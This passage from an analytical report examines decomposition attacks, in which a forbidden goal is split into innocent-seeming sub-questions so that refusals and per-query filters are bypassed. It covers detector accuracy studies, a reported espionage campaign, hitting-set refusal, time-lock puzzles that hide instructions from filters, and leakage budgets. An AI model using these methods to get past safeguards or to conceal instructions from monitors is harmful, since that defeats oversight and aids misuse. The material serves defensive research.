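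Fifty questions is also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from all such questions, the standard error of a percentage near one half would be about seven points. The table is therefore a poor guide to which method is better when two differ by a few points, though the gain over the small model alone is probably real.

GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the sub-questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, so both models refused more than half of the questions that the small model had written to look harmless. The attack still worked with the answers it got. Partial answers can be enough for a multiple-choice question, because an attacker who can rule out two options has a fair chance of choosing correctly between the other two. They would not be enough to build an agent, which would not run with half of its parts missing.

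On ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model answered willingly, the attackers got fewer right by splitting the questions than by asking them directly. So the gains on refused questions came from getting past the refusal, not from better reasoning. Accuracy on the refused questions rose as the attacker asked more sub-questions.

How much the attacker gains depends on what the attacker already knows. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger downloadable models in place of the small one. Qwen2.5-72B got 68% right alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B got 73% both alone and with GPT-5, though Gemini 2.5 raised it to 85%. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with GPT-5, but it started low partly because of its own refusals. The team spent less effort tuning these attacks, so better-tuned ones might gain more.

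The cyber-security set had only 15 questions and showed smaller gains, partly because the strong models refused fewer of the originals.

### Recognising sub-questions one at a time

The same study tested how well a detector can pick out the harmful sub-questions from their text alone. It reports the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful question a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

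| Detector | Sub-questions from decomposition | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as Meta released it | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| The same detector after training on these attacks | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Brown and colleagues trained the detector on a fifth of the questions, which were written by the same attacking model as the rest. A supplier would seldom have that advantage. Even with it, the detector would rank the harmless question above the harmful one in about a quarter of the pairs.

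Harmful questions are rare in practice, so a detector with an AUC of 0.76 would mostly flag harmless ones. The team calculated that if one question in a hundred is harmful and the detector must catch 90% of those, only 1.5% of the questions it flags would be harmful, compared with 1% if it flagged every question.

The harmless questions in this test came from splitting WMDP questions that models answer without refusing. The same small model wrote the harmless and harmful questions, and both sets covered the same subjects. This makes the test closer to the filter's real problem, where a holder's question and an ordinary specialist's question may differ very little. An easier test, such as separating questions about pathogens from questions about holidays, would show little about how a detector treats biologists.

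### Whether stronger answering models give more help

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied only the model that answered the questions. They used 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 domains ranging from phishing to chemistry. A model without safeguards turned each goal into five neutral-looking questions. The answering model received each question as if in a new conversation, and the model without safeguards then combined the answers. Four language models compared the results from two answering models for the same goal and voted for the result that would help more in practice. A verdict needed at least three votes.

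Within the Qwen3 family (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and the Gemma 3 family (1 to 27 billion), larger models tended to give more help. Differences between families depended less on size. DeepSeek's chat model did worse than several much smaller ones and refused 11% of the questions outright, the highest rate of the eight models. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% outright. In another 19% of cases it expressed some reluctance but still gave relevant information that the assembling model could use.

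About 90% of the answers from the eight models tested by Liao and colleagues contained no refusal. In the earlier experiment by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer than half of the sub-questions. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of questions. Brown and colleagues took their sub-questions from expert biology questions chosen because a model refused them, while Liao and colleagues used more general questions about a wide range of subjects. The number of pieces a filter lets through therefore depends heavily on the subject and on how specific the pieces have to be.

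The judges agreed more often on some pairs of models than on others. All four chose the same winner for 75% of the goals when comparing Qwen3-32B with the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, but for only 20.5% when comparing it with GPT-5.2. Kappa for the GPT-5.2 comparison was 0.066, where zero means agreement no better than chance. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that very small models help less, and weaker evidence that one strong model helps more than another.

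The team also had judges score each result separately from 0 to 1 for how convincing and specific it was. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98 and Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.85. Such a small model is unlikely to give nearly as much working help with 600 harmful goals, so the judges probably gave high scores to text that sounded specific. No human experts checked the results. The study also didn't compare the method with direct requests, so it ranks the answering models but doesn't show how much splitting the goals into questions contributed.

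Liao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect more help from better models. Let k be the number of sub-questions, and let Δ be the model's average excess loss, which measures how much worse it predicts the answers than an ideal model of its training data would. The probability of assembling a forbidden result from the real model's answers then differs from the same probability for the ideal model by at most

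√(kΔ/2).

As a model improves, Δ shrinks and the two probabilities move together. If the training data contain the ingredients of the forbidden result, the better model becomes more likely to supply them. Otherwise, the formula doesn't imply that the risk rises.

The limit is also loose. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than one, so with five questions the formula adds information only if Δ, the excess for a whole answer, is below 0.4. For an answer of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), that means an average of less than 0.008 per token, which is a demanding standard. The theorem describes a mechanism, and using it to predict the risk from a particular model would be a mistake.

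A small experiment supports the mechanism. Researchers took 100 harmless how-to instructions, broke each into separate facts, and added only the facts to the training text of very small models. The wider models, which have more capacity, gave a higher probability to the complete instructions, even though they had never seen them.

### Cases outside the laboratory

In these experiments, researchers arranged for the attacker to split the task. The clearest case of criminals doing this on purpose comes from a report Anthropic published in November 2025 on a cyber-espionage campaign. According to Brown and colleagues, who summarise the report, the attackers broke multi-stage intrusions into many requests that each seemed plausible in isolation, and kept track of the context across sessions. Anthropic responded partly by banning the accounts involved. The campaign goes beyond the oracle case because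 the AI helped run the operation as well as answering questions.

Brown and colleagues also treat the job fraud and the Las Vegas explosion as examples of decomposition, but the evidence that anyone split up those requests deliberately is weaker. Job applications come in stages, so an honest applicant would also ask for help with the cover letter and the interview separately. The Las Vegas attacker may have just asked what he wanted to know, since nothing in the account of his case suggests that he broke up a larger request to get past a safeguard.

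A per-query filter faces much the same difficulty in all three cases, but a defence based on signs of evasion could miss people who were not trying to evade anything. The Las Vegas case is also weak evidence of how well people can plan a decomposition, because we have no sign that the man involved planned one.

Such cases also don't show how common the practice is, because a company can report only the misuse it notices. Liao and colleagues point out that an estimate would require private usage records that they don't have. The accounts don't establish how much the offenders could have done without AI.

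### From these tasks to agent designs

The flawed programs in the experiment by Jones and colleagues are the closest match to an agent design. A strong model wrote the difficult, harmless part, and somebody else made a small forbidden change. The shop agent has the same structure, since the oracle supplies ordinary software and the holder adds the unchecked link between the model and the supplier's website. The 43% success rate does not apply to the shop agent, because a human engineer can run the program, see why it fails and try again.

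Multiple-choice questions are much further from design work, because the options suggest what to ask and a designer has no such list. In some of the examples that Glukhov and colleagues and Brown and colleagues print, the small model's questions just go through the listed options one by one.

Each test question also has only one correct option, whereas a design needs many correct parts at once. However, the biology attackers could not check their answers in a laboratory, while someone building software can usually test a part and ask again.

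The biology results probably understate how much someone could learn from an oracle about designing an agent, because models refuse some biology questions. A sub-question about a dangerous organism often still names the organism or one of its genes, which gives the answering model a reason to refuse and the detector something to recognise. Questions about the parts of a software agent seldom contain such clues. An oracle would therefore probably answer more of them, and a detector would probably do worse than the 0.60 or 0.76 above, but these studies did not test that. One of the 12 domains in the study by Liao and colleagues is AI and machine learning, but their example for it is sabotaging the data used to train a model, which is a different task from designing an agent.

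Among the larger helpers, Qwen3-235B gained nothing measurable from GPT-5, which fits the earlier point that a capable holder may get little uplift on a simple software agent. A holder who has never trained an agent has more to learn, like the small model in the biology test. But a multiple-choice test cannot measure whether that holder could use the answers to train an agent.

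## What a filter can do when it sees one question at a time

The detectors in these experiments often misclassified questions, so a supplier might hope that a better detector would solve the problem. Suppose a per-query filter could always identify which part of an agent a question concerns, what a good answer would contain and what people could do with that answer. It would still have no record of other questions and no information about the person asking.

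### Two people with the same question

Even this filter fails if three premises hold:

- The answers to a certain set of questions give the holder everything they still need for the agent design.
- Ordinary users ask each of those questions too.
- The filter decides from the current exchange alone.

A student writing a note-taking program asks how a program can store notes and find the relevant ones later. The holder asks the same question for the shop agent's memory. The two exchanges are identical, so any rule that looks only at the exchange must treat both people alike. The filter must either allow every question in the set, which gives the holder the design, or refuse at least one and so also refuse the ordinary users who ask it. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about language models in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, and add that better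 classification of the current request cannot resolve the ambiguity. The danger comes from somebody combining the answer with others, and the request does not show whether that will happen.

Refusing at random doesn't help either. Suppose the filter tosses a coin and refuses half of all questions about the parts of an agent. A holder who asks seven such questions once each gets all seven answers with a probability of 0.5^7, or 0.8%. But the filter does not remember its refusals, so the holder can ask again. If each attempt passes with probability r and the holder makes up to R attempts per question, the chance of getting all n answers is

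(1 − (1 − r)ᴿ)ⁿ.

Someone who tries each of the seven questions up to five times has an 80% chance of getting all of them answered. The same filter refuses half of the students the first time they ask.

The premise about ordinary users is the easiest of the three to doubt, because a real project may need questions that hardly anyone else asks. But even a partial overlap limits the filter's advantage. If 95% of the holder's questions follow the same pattern as ordinary ones and 5% contain a telltale detail, the share of the holder's questions that a filter blocks can be at most five percentage points higher than the share of ordinary questions it blocks. The holder may also notice the telltale detail and leave it out.

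Sun and colleagues tested how much requests differ when two people want the same code for different purposes. They took forbidden cyber-security programs, listed the pieces of code that each one needs, and had language models write requests for the same pieces in harmless settings. They kept a request only if the code it produced passed the same tests. A filter based on word patterns at first distinguished the harmless requests from the others almost perfectly, because it had learned a fixed 162-character opening that the researchers' procedure had put into the harmless ones. Without that opening, it did no better than chance, although it could still recognise that a request concerned one of the listed pieces. The experiment supports the argument that a filter will treat people alike if they ask the same question, but it cannot show how often real users ask for such pieces, because the researchers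 made the matching requests themselves.

### Ten questions in a million

Forbidden projects are presumably rare, so even a filter much better than the detectors tested so far would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an oracle receives a million questions about planning, and ten of them belong to a forbidden project. The table compares a filter that finds some difference in wording between these ten and the rest with filters that find none.

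| Filter | Project questions blocked, of 10 | Ordinary questions blocked, of 999,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 90% of project questions and 1% of ordinary ones | 9 | About 10,000 |
| Finds no difference, blocks 1% of all questions | 0.1 on average | About 10,000 |
| Finds no difference, blocks 90% of all questions | 9 | About 900,000 |

In the top row, only about one blocked question in 1,100 belongs to the project. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block at most nine ordinary questions in the million, and few classifiers of ordinary language are that accurate.

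Whether 10,000 false blocks are too many depends on what happens after a block. If the user only sees a refusal, 99% of ordinary questions still get an answer, and a holder who has nine of ten questions blocked probably can't complete the design. A supplier might accept that. If the supplier suspends accounts or has staff investigate each case, the same filter does far more harm. At ten minutes per case, staff would spend almost 1,700 hours to find nine questions, and they would have to recognise those nine even though each looks innocent on its own.

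So the filter in the top row would be quite useful, but it cannot exist when project questions and ordinary ones are worded identically. Any filter would then block the same share of both.

### Withholding one piece from everyone

A filter that perfectly understands each question can still stop the design by refusing to give information the asker needs to complete it. It must refuse that information to everyone, and if there are several ways to build the agent, it must block all of them.

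Suppose, as an invented example, that five parts are relevant to the shop agent, and that ordinary users ask about each of them this many times a day:

| Part | Ordinary questions a day |
|---|---|
| Control loop | 500,000 |
| Planning | 40,000 |
| Memory | 30,000 |
| Ordering connection (a direct link to a wholesaler's ordering system) | 20,000 |
| Browser control (software that operates a web page as a person would) | 5,000 |

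Three combinations are enough for a working agent, and all of them include the control loop. The first adds planning and the ordering connection, the second adds memory and the ordering connection, and the third adds memory and browser control.

The supplier has to refuse at least one part of every combination. Mathematicians call such a set of refused parts a hitting set, and the supplier wants the one that inconveniences ordinary users least.

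| Parts refused | Combination left open | Ordinary questions refused a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering connection | Loop, memory and browser control | 20,000 |
| Ordering connection and browser control | None | 25,000 |
| Planning and memory | None | 70,000 |
| Control loop | None | 500,000 |

Refusing the control loop is the simplest rule, but refusing two rarer parts does the same job at a twentieth of the cost.

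The best choice of what to refuse depends on what the holder already knows. If the holder can write the ordering connection without help, refusing questions about it achieves nothing, and the holder needs only the loop and either planning or memory. The filter can then block the design with the fewest refusals, 70,000 a day, by refusing questions about planning and memory. If the holder can also write the loop and the planning part, they can complete one combination without asking anything, so no filter can prevent it.

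According to a proof by Sun and colleagues, a filter that cannot tell who will combine the answers is completely safe only if it refuses questions about at least one part of every dangerous combination. If its refusals leave one combination open, the oracle may answer a question about each part. The exchanges look the same whether those answers go to several unconnected people or all to one recipient, so the filter cannot rule out that one recipient has them all.

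They also calculated how many benign requests a filter would block to prevent 91 forbidden programming tasks, which needed 365 pieces in total. If people asked for every piece equally often, refusing one piece per task would block 91 of every 365 matched benign requests, or 24.9%. In their collection of 11,393 matched requests, each piece had between 10 and 53 requests, and refusing the rarest piece of each task lowered the share blocked to 17.5%. In a smaller comparison, choosing which pieces to refuse in advance blocked 17.1% of matched requests, while a filter that decided as requests arrived, using a record of every piece already released, blocked 22.4%.

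These percentages are a poor guide to how many of its users' questions a supplier would block. The number of requests per piece reflects how many rewritten versions passed the researchers' tests, not how many people want the piece. The percentages also cover only matched requests. If those made up 5% of all questions, blocking 17.5% of them would affect about 0.9% of all questions. Requests for the general-purpose parts of an agent could make up a much larger share, but nobody has measured it.

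A supplier can withhold a necessary piece of the design without affecting ordinary users if none of them ask for it. Among the pieces that every version of the design needs, the supplier should therefore look for the one ordinary users request least. A loop around an existing model has no good candidate, because many ordinary users ask about every part, and the person building the loop can write the unchecked link between model and tool without help.

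The supplier can filter more effectively if the oracle itself is the model inside the loop, because the holder then needs an answer from it at every step. The filter could block answers that give the next action in a form that a program can carry out. But a company that runs an ordinary customer-service program needs answers in that form too, and a shopkeeper who asks what to reorder this week wants the same kind of advice in words.

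Questions about training a new agent are more promising candidates for refusal, such as how to keep thousands of processors working together for weeks, or how to score practice tasks that last for hours. Few ordinary users ask these questions, and most who do are specialists with colleagues who can help, so refusing might be tolerable. But if these specialists can manage without the oracle, so can a holder who employs similar specialists, which limits the benefit of refusing. Refusal would mostly affect holders without experienced staff, whom decomposition already helps least.

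A holder can also split the withheld piece again. The question about thousands of processors breaks down into questions about network congestion, failed disks and saving progress, each of which many more people ask for ordinary reasons. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers the extreme case, in which the pieces are single letters. Every forbidden text consists of letters, and a useful model must be allowed to print them, but someone who can ask for the right letters in the right order already knows the text. As the pieces get smaller, the holder has to supply more of the structure that joins them, and at some point, which depends on the holder, further splitting gains nothing. Glukhov and colleagues think the risk has to be assessed case by case.

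If an architecture is beyond human understanding, its central idea might be the best piece to withhold, since no ordinary user would ask for it. The filter would have to recognise that idea in an answer even though nobody had seen it before. Assuming perfect understanding means assuming the filter can do this.

### What happens when the filter can misunderstand

Glukhov and colleagues give two arguments that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. One uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. Under the theorem, if some programs show a behaviour and others do not, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it shows that behaviour. Working as an agent would be one such behaviour.

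The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real machines. They point to virus detection as a sign that the problem is still hard in practice. A cautious supplier could refuse every program that the filter cannot verify, which would block many harmless programs but let no agent through. But even an infallible filter would achieve little against decomposition, because the parts that the holder requests are not agents and the filter would correctly pass them all.

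The other argument concerns answers. Suppose the model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule the user describes, and the filter checks the result without access to the rule. Suppose also that an encoded version of a forbidden text counts as forbidden whenever the user can decode it. For any sentence, however harmless, some rule turns a forbidden text into exactly that sentence, and the filter cannot exclude the possibility that the user has this rule. The filter must therefore either refuse everything or allow everything.

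This proof is valid, but its standard is extremely strict, since a filter would have to refuse anything that could conceivably be a coded message. In practice, the user must tell the model which rule to apply, and a filter can read that instruction. Current models also make mistakes when they apply complicated rules, although Glukhov and colleagues expect the ability to run code to help. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover filters that examine the question and answer together, as a per-query filter may do.

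They add a worst case that doesn't depend on such a standard. Even if a filter permits only two different answers, each exchange can carry one bit of information, so someone could collect a forbidden text bit by bit. At eight bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 exchanges, and the filter would have to fail to catch the strange instruction every time. The example proves that the leak is possible in theory, but someone who could ask ordinary questions would have no reason to use this method.

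Glukhov and colleagues consider a fixed list of approved questions and answers to be the alternative that is safe against coded messages. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the supplier can replace it with a lookup table. In theory, the supplier could then check every combination of answers for danger, but there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five answers from a list of 1,000. The oracle would also be of little use, since people want it mainly for questions that nobody has approved in advance.

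In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to show a different kind of limit on a filter placed in front of an untrusted model. The filter's designers can question the model while training the filter, but they cannot inspect its internal workings. Given any sufficiently varied source of innocent questions, they show how to construct a model and a source of disguised harmful questions for it. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these questions from the innocent ones.

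The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard version, the maker multiplies two secret primes, chooses a starting number and asks for the result of squaring it many times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product each time. For example, the primes could be 7 and 11, whose product is 77, with a starting number of 2 and ten squarings. Without the primes, a solver has to do the squarings one after another to get 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. The maker, who knows the primes, can instead divide 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder 4 and calculate 2^4 = 16. With very large primes and billions of squarings, researchers know of no comparable shortcut without the primes, and extra computers hardly speed up the work.

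The construction puts such a puzzle in a text that reads like an ordinary question, and solving the puzzle reveals a hidden instruction. The model has enough time to solve it and then follows the instruction. The filter runs faster and doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't in practice distinguish the text from an innocent question.

Other theorems in the paper remove the limit on the filter's speed, within reason, but assume that the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has published a key for the attacker to use. Ball and colleagues also show that filters which rewrite suspicious questions can fail if a hidden mark in a text can survive the rewriting.

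These results concern what can exist and do not show that any deployed model unpacks hidden instructions. Ball and colleagues say that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They answer this objection with the example of a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that handle digital money), which people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. The comparison is a fair warning against dismissing an attack because it looks artificial, but it is not evidence that this attack will work on real models.

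The theorems apply less strongly to a truthful oracle. An oracle that answers only the visible question would not look for a hidden one, so the attacker would need an oracle that was dishonest or had been tampered with. The theorems' assumption that the filter is faster than the model is also questionable. Ball and colleagues ask why a supplier with a trusted filter as capable as the model would use the untrusted model at all. But a supplier that trusts its oracle could run it twice, once to answer the question and once to judge the exchange, using roughly twice the computation. The filter would then no longer be faster than the model, but this would not help against decomposition, because the second run would still see only a question that a student might have asked.

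Their result on filtering answers is more relevant to unfamiliar designs. For any model, they construct a second model and a standard of harm by which all the second model's answers are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The standard is artificial, because it classes an answer as harmful based on a puzzle hidden inside it. Ball and colleagues still draw the general lesson that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to judge how harmful it is. This might apply to an agent design beyond human understanding, if nobody could tell from the text what the machine would do.

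Ball and colleagues apply this to a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to build a "Scientist AI" and use it as a guard for more agentic systems. The Scientist AI would explain the world but pursue no goals, much like an oracle. Ball and colleagues argue that such a guard could not reliably block every harmful question to a more powerful system. Bengio and colleagues say that the guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees.

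For the simplest agent designs, the 2023 and 2025 results add little to the case against a per-query filter, because they concern meanings that a filter fails to detect. A holder who asks ordinary programming questions hides no meaning in them, and the argument from two people asking the same question works even if the filter interprets every question correctly.

### Hiding the question from the oracle itself

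Cryptographers have studied a stronger kind of concealment, called instance hiding, in which someone gets an answer from an oracle without revealing the question. *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, by Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, describes the problem with two players. The first wants to know the value of a function f for some input x but cannot calculate it. The second can calculate f and will do so for any input. The first player turns x into a disguised input y, asks for f(y) and works out f(x) from the reply. The scheme succeeds if the second player cannot infer the instance, x, from y.

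Their main result was negative. As *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) summarises it, a computer with realistic limits on its time cannot get the value of an NP-hard function from a single oracle while hiding everything except the length of the input. NP-hard functions, which include many timetabling problems, are at least as hard to compute as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of problem classes each apparently harder than the one below, does not collapse. A collapse would mean that all the classes above some rung are the same, which most computer scientists think is very unlikely.

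The result applies to perfect hiding. Mu and Vasudevan showed in *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs* that allowing a negligible leak does not make hiding possible for NP-hard problems either, at least when the oracle must also prove its answers correct. They note that perfect hiding does work for some problems with a suitable mathematical structure.

The result is different with several oracles that cannot talk to each other. According to *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles*, two are enough for any function with a yes-or-no value if they never communicate. If they may agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate while they answer, as many oracles as the input has bits are enough. A per-query filter is in much the same position as these oracles, because it cannot compare one question with the next. An oracle whose filter keeps a record of every question is closer to the single oracle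 in the negative result.

*Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup, 1991) describes a method that shifts the input by random amounts and reconstructs the wanted value from the replies. A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which replaces every number with its remainder after division by 11. The function is f(x) = x², but the holder knows only that it is quadratic. The holder wants f(3), which the filter forbids.

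The holder picks a random shift, say 5, and adds it to 3 once, twice and three times. This gives 8, 13 and 18, which are 8, 2 and 7 modulo 11. The three questions and their answers are:

| Question | Calculation | Answer modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| f(8) | 64 | 9 |
| f(2) | 4 | 4 |
| f(7) | 49 | 5 |

For any quadratic function, the value one step before three evenly spaced points is three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third. Here that gives 3 × 9 − 3 × 4 + 5 = 20, which is 9 modulo 11. This is correct, since 3² = 9. (The answer to the first question is also 9, but only by coincidence, because 8 equals −3 modulo 11.)

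No single question gives the filter any information about the 3. If the shift is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, then 3 plus the shift is equally likely to be any of those numbers, and the same would be true for any other secret input. But someone who knows the method and sees both questions, 8 and then 2, can subtract to find the shift of 5 and then the secret 3. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that in a related class of schemes, too, one question reveals only the size of the input, but two may be enough to compute the input itself. Remembering a second question does not always help, however. *Locally Random Reductions* describes schemes in which several questions, up to a chosen number, still look random when examined together.

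The example is also a hitting-set problem. Any three values determine a quadratic function, so the holder can recover f(3) from any three of the other ten. To protect that one value, the filter would have to refuse f(3) and at least eight of the other ten questions.

The method works because an exact equation connects the function's values at different inputs. Questions about agent designs have no such structure. No equation connects the answer to "How should an agent store its memories?" with the answers to three unrelated questions chosen at random, and the holder cannot add a random shift to an English sentence and subtract it from the reply. A question in plain language has to name its subject, and splitting a design into such questions hides the purpose of each one but not its content.

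For the same reason, the negative result on single oracles does not protect the supplier. For a particular class of exactly defined functions, it rules out hiding everything about a question except its length. A holder does not need to hide that much, because the filter can detect that a question is about memory as long as it cannot identify which of the many people who ask about memory belongs to a forbidden project.

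A filter for plain language can also refuse questions and answers it cannot read. This option is missing from the arithmetic example because the number 8 looks no more suspicious than any other number, while a scrambled sentence stands out among ordinary questions. Few people would notice the rule. Some programmers would lose help with encrypted files or unusual data formats, but a supplier could probably accept that. The rule would force the holder to write readable questions, but all ten questions about the shop agent are already readable.

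## Limiting how much the answers reveal in total

A per-query filter fails against decomposition because it checks each answer separately. A supplier could instead limit how much the answers reveal in total. Statisticians worked on this problem long before language models existed, because combining harmless totals from a database can still expose one person's information.

### Totals that expose one person

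Suppose a company lets its managers query the payroll database for totals, but blocks any query about fewer than ten people. A manager asks for the combined salary of the 12 people in the sales office and gets £480,000. She then asks for the combined salary of the 11 who joined before June and gets £431,000. The one person who joined later must earn £49,000. Both queries followed the rule, and the manager did the subtraction herself. Raising the minimum to 500 people would not help, because she could subtract a total for 500 people from a total for 501.

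Removing names does not solve the problem either. Glukhov and colleagues recount that early privacy methods stripped names and other identifiers from databases, but outsiders could still pick out people with an unusual combination of attributes, especially if they had background information. Someone who already knows most of an agent design has a similar advantage.

The database could add a random error to each answer. In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed how large those errors have to be. In their model, the database stores one secret bit about each of n people, such as whether they have a certain disease. A user may ask how many people in any group have the disease, and every answer is wrong by at most E. Someone who asks about every group can recover the secrets of all but 4E people.

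In the proof, the user looks for any list of n bits that agrees with every answer to within E. If this list marks m people with the disease as healthy, the true count for that group is m, while the list gives 0. The database's answer for the group is within E of both numbers, so m is at most 2E. By the same argument, the list marks at most 2E healthy people as ill, so it contains at most 4E mistakes. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the user gets at least 960 right.

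Nobody could ask about every group among 1,000 people, because that would take 2^1000 questions. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that if the errors are much smaller than √n, asking about a feasible number of randomly chosen groups is enough to recover almost all the secrets. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so errors of a few people per answer protect hardly anyone. A database must therefore either make fairly large errors or limit how many questions it answers.

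### A budget for privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and other researchers introduced in 2006, turns this trade-off into a rule. A randomised method of answering satisfies the rule with parameter ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible replies,

P(reply in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(reply in S, given D′).

With ε = 0.1, including a person's record can make any reply at most about 10.5% more likely, so the reply reveals little about that person.

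Privacy losses add up over several answers. If k answers each satisfy the rule with ε, together they satisfy it with kε. A database's owner can therefore fix a total, called the privacy budget, and divide it among the questions. For a question about how many people have a disease, a standard method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ten questions share a budget of 1 equally, each gets 0.1, and the answers are off by ten people on average. If 1,000 questions share it, the average error is 1,000 people. That may be acceptable in a city of a million but would make the figures useless in a village.

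Only part of differential privacy carries over to an oracle. It hides facts about individuals but deliberately preserves general facts, so that researchers can still learn from the data that smoking causes cancer. A method for building an agent is a general fact, so differential privacy would not hide it. Adding noise also works poorly for an oracle, because a count that is off by ten can still help a hospital planner, but a program with ten random errors usually won't run. An oracle's supplier can still borrow the accounting by scoring how much each answer reveals and limiting the total.

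### Leakage per answer and in total

Glukhov and colleagues worked out such an accounting for language models. For the theory, they take the leakage score from their experiment, average it over the answers that the model might give and add up the scores of all forbidden answers. The expected leakage is

Σₕ P(h) Σₐ p(a | h) × log( p(a | h) / p(a) ),

where h is a possible record of the exchanges, a runs over the forbidden answers, and p is the attacker's confidence. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An attacker who goes from 50% confidence in the correct forbidden answer to certainty has gained one bit, and one who starts at 25% has gained two.

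Unlike mutual information, the usual measure in information theory, this measure ignores permitted answers. Someone who asks for a forbidden design and becomes convinced of a harmless one has learned something, but the supplier has no reason to prevent that.

The supplier then chooses a limit ε for the expected leakage of a single answer. The limit must hold for every question and for every attacker in a group that the supplier has specified in advance. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers together leak at most

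kε + D.

The term D measures how well the answers predict each other for someone who already knows the forbidden answer. It is zero if, given the forbidden answer, the other answers are independent of each other or completely fixed.

An example shows why D matters. Suppose the forbidden fact is whether two switches are in the same position, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The holder asks about the left switch, then the right. Either answer alone leaves the holder's confidence at 50%, so it leaks nothing about the forbidden fact. Both answers together reveal the fact, which is a leak of one bit. D accounts for the whole bit, because anyone who knows whether the positions match can work out the right switch's position from the left's.

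The parts of an agent design may well behave like the switches. An answer about memory is of little use to the forbidden project without a planning method that fits it. If so, most of the danger lies in D, which a limit on each answer does not directly control. The theorem is still correct, but a supplier who wants a guarantee also has to estimate D, which means examining combinations of answers.

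### Answering one question in 500

To keep each answer below the limit, Glukhov and colleagues propose a mechanism that gives the real answer only some of the time. They adapted it from a survey technique in which chance partly determines each reply, so that no single reply exposes the respondent. If L is the most that any single answer could leak, the oracle answers with probability

t = ε / L,

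or always, if L is no larger than ε. Otherwise it returns an empty reply.

Suppose a supplier allows one bit of leakage over 1,000 questions and D is zero. Each question's share is 0.001 bit. If an answer can leak up to 0.5 bit, then t = 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the oracle answers one question in 500. Someone who asks all 1,000 questions gets two answers on average.

This works against a holder who needs many parts. If the holder needs seven answers and spreads the 1,000 attempts evenly over them, the chance of getting all seven is about 1 in 17,000. Random refusal fails in a per-query filter because the holder can keep trying, but here every attempt uses up part of the allowance. The supplier therefore has to count the questions, and a holder may reset the count by opening a new account.

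The mechanism also makes the oracle less useful to everyone other than the attacker. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if empty replies are worthless, the mechanism reduces the oracle's expected usefulness to exactly a fraction t of what it was, wherever the supplier applies it. In the example, the answer to a student's question about storing notes keeps 0.2% of its expected value.

The figure of 0.5 bit is also favourable to the supplier. How much an answer leaks depends on what the holder believed before, and a conclusive answer leaks most to a holder who thought the truth unlikely. The next table uses the same limit of 0.001 bit per question.

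| Holder's confidence in the forbidden answer beforehand | Leakage if one answer makes the holder certain | Share of questions the oracle may answer |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.5 bit | 1 in 500 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 1 in 6,600 |
| One in a million | 19.9 bits | 1 in 19,900 |

A single ordinary programming answer will almost never take someone from one in a million to certainty. But someone who already has every part except one may make a large jump after getting the last one, and the supplier must either include such people in the calculation or give up the guarantee against them.

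The mechanism has a different weakness in the switches example. No single answer about the switches reveals anything, so L is zero and the mechanism answers both questions every time. Although it refuses most questions when single answers are revealing, it refuses none when only the combination of answers is dangerous.

### What any such limit costs

A cleverer mechanism might refuse less, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a bound for every mechanism that respects the limit. It assumes that ordinary users want to learn something too, and measures in bits how much one exchange teaches them. This is at most

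ε + U + V.

Here U is how uncertain the user would still be about their own question if they knew the forbidden answer, and V is how much the exchange raises the attacker's confidence in permitted answers. The bound applies to every pairing of a forbidden question with an attacker, so the pairing with the smallest U + V gives the tightest bound.

Suppose a user asks which of eight equally likely storage methods suits a program with many notes. A full answer provides three bits of information. If the forbidden design specifies the method, anyone who knew the design would know the answer, so U is zero. The user can then learn at most 0.001 bit, unless the same answer also leads attackers towards permitted conclusions. Knowing the design doesn't help answer a question about French cooking, so U is large and the bound allows a full answer.

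The loss therefore falls on questions that overlap with the forbidden subject. For a dangerous virus, the people asking them might be a small group of specialists. An agent design overlaps with most of ordinary programming, so the same theorem permits a much larger loss. The actual loss would depend on how much a correct design reveals about the answers to ordinary questions, which nobody has measured.

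### Leakage about a design nobody has written

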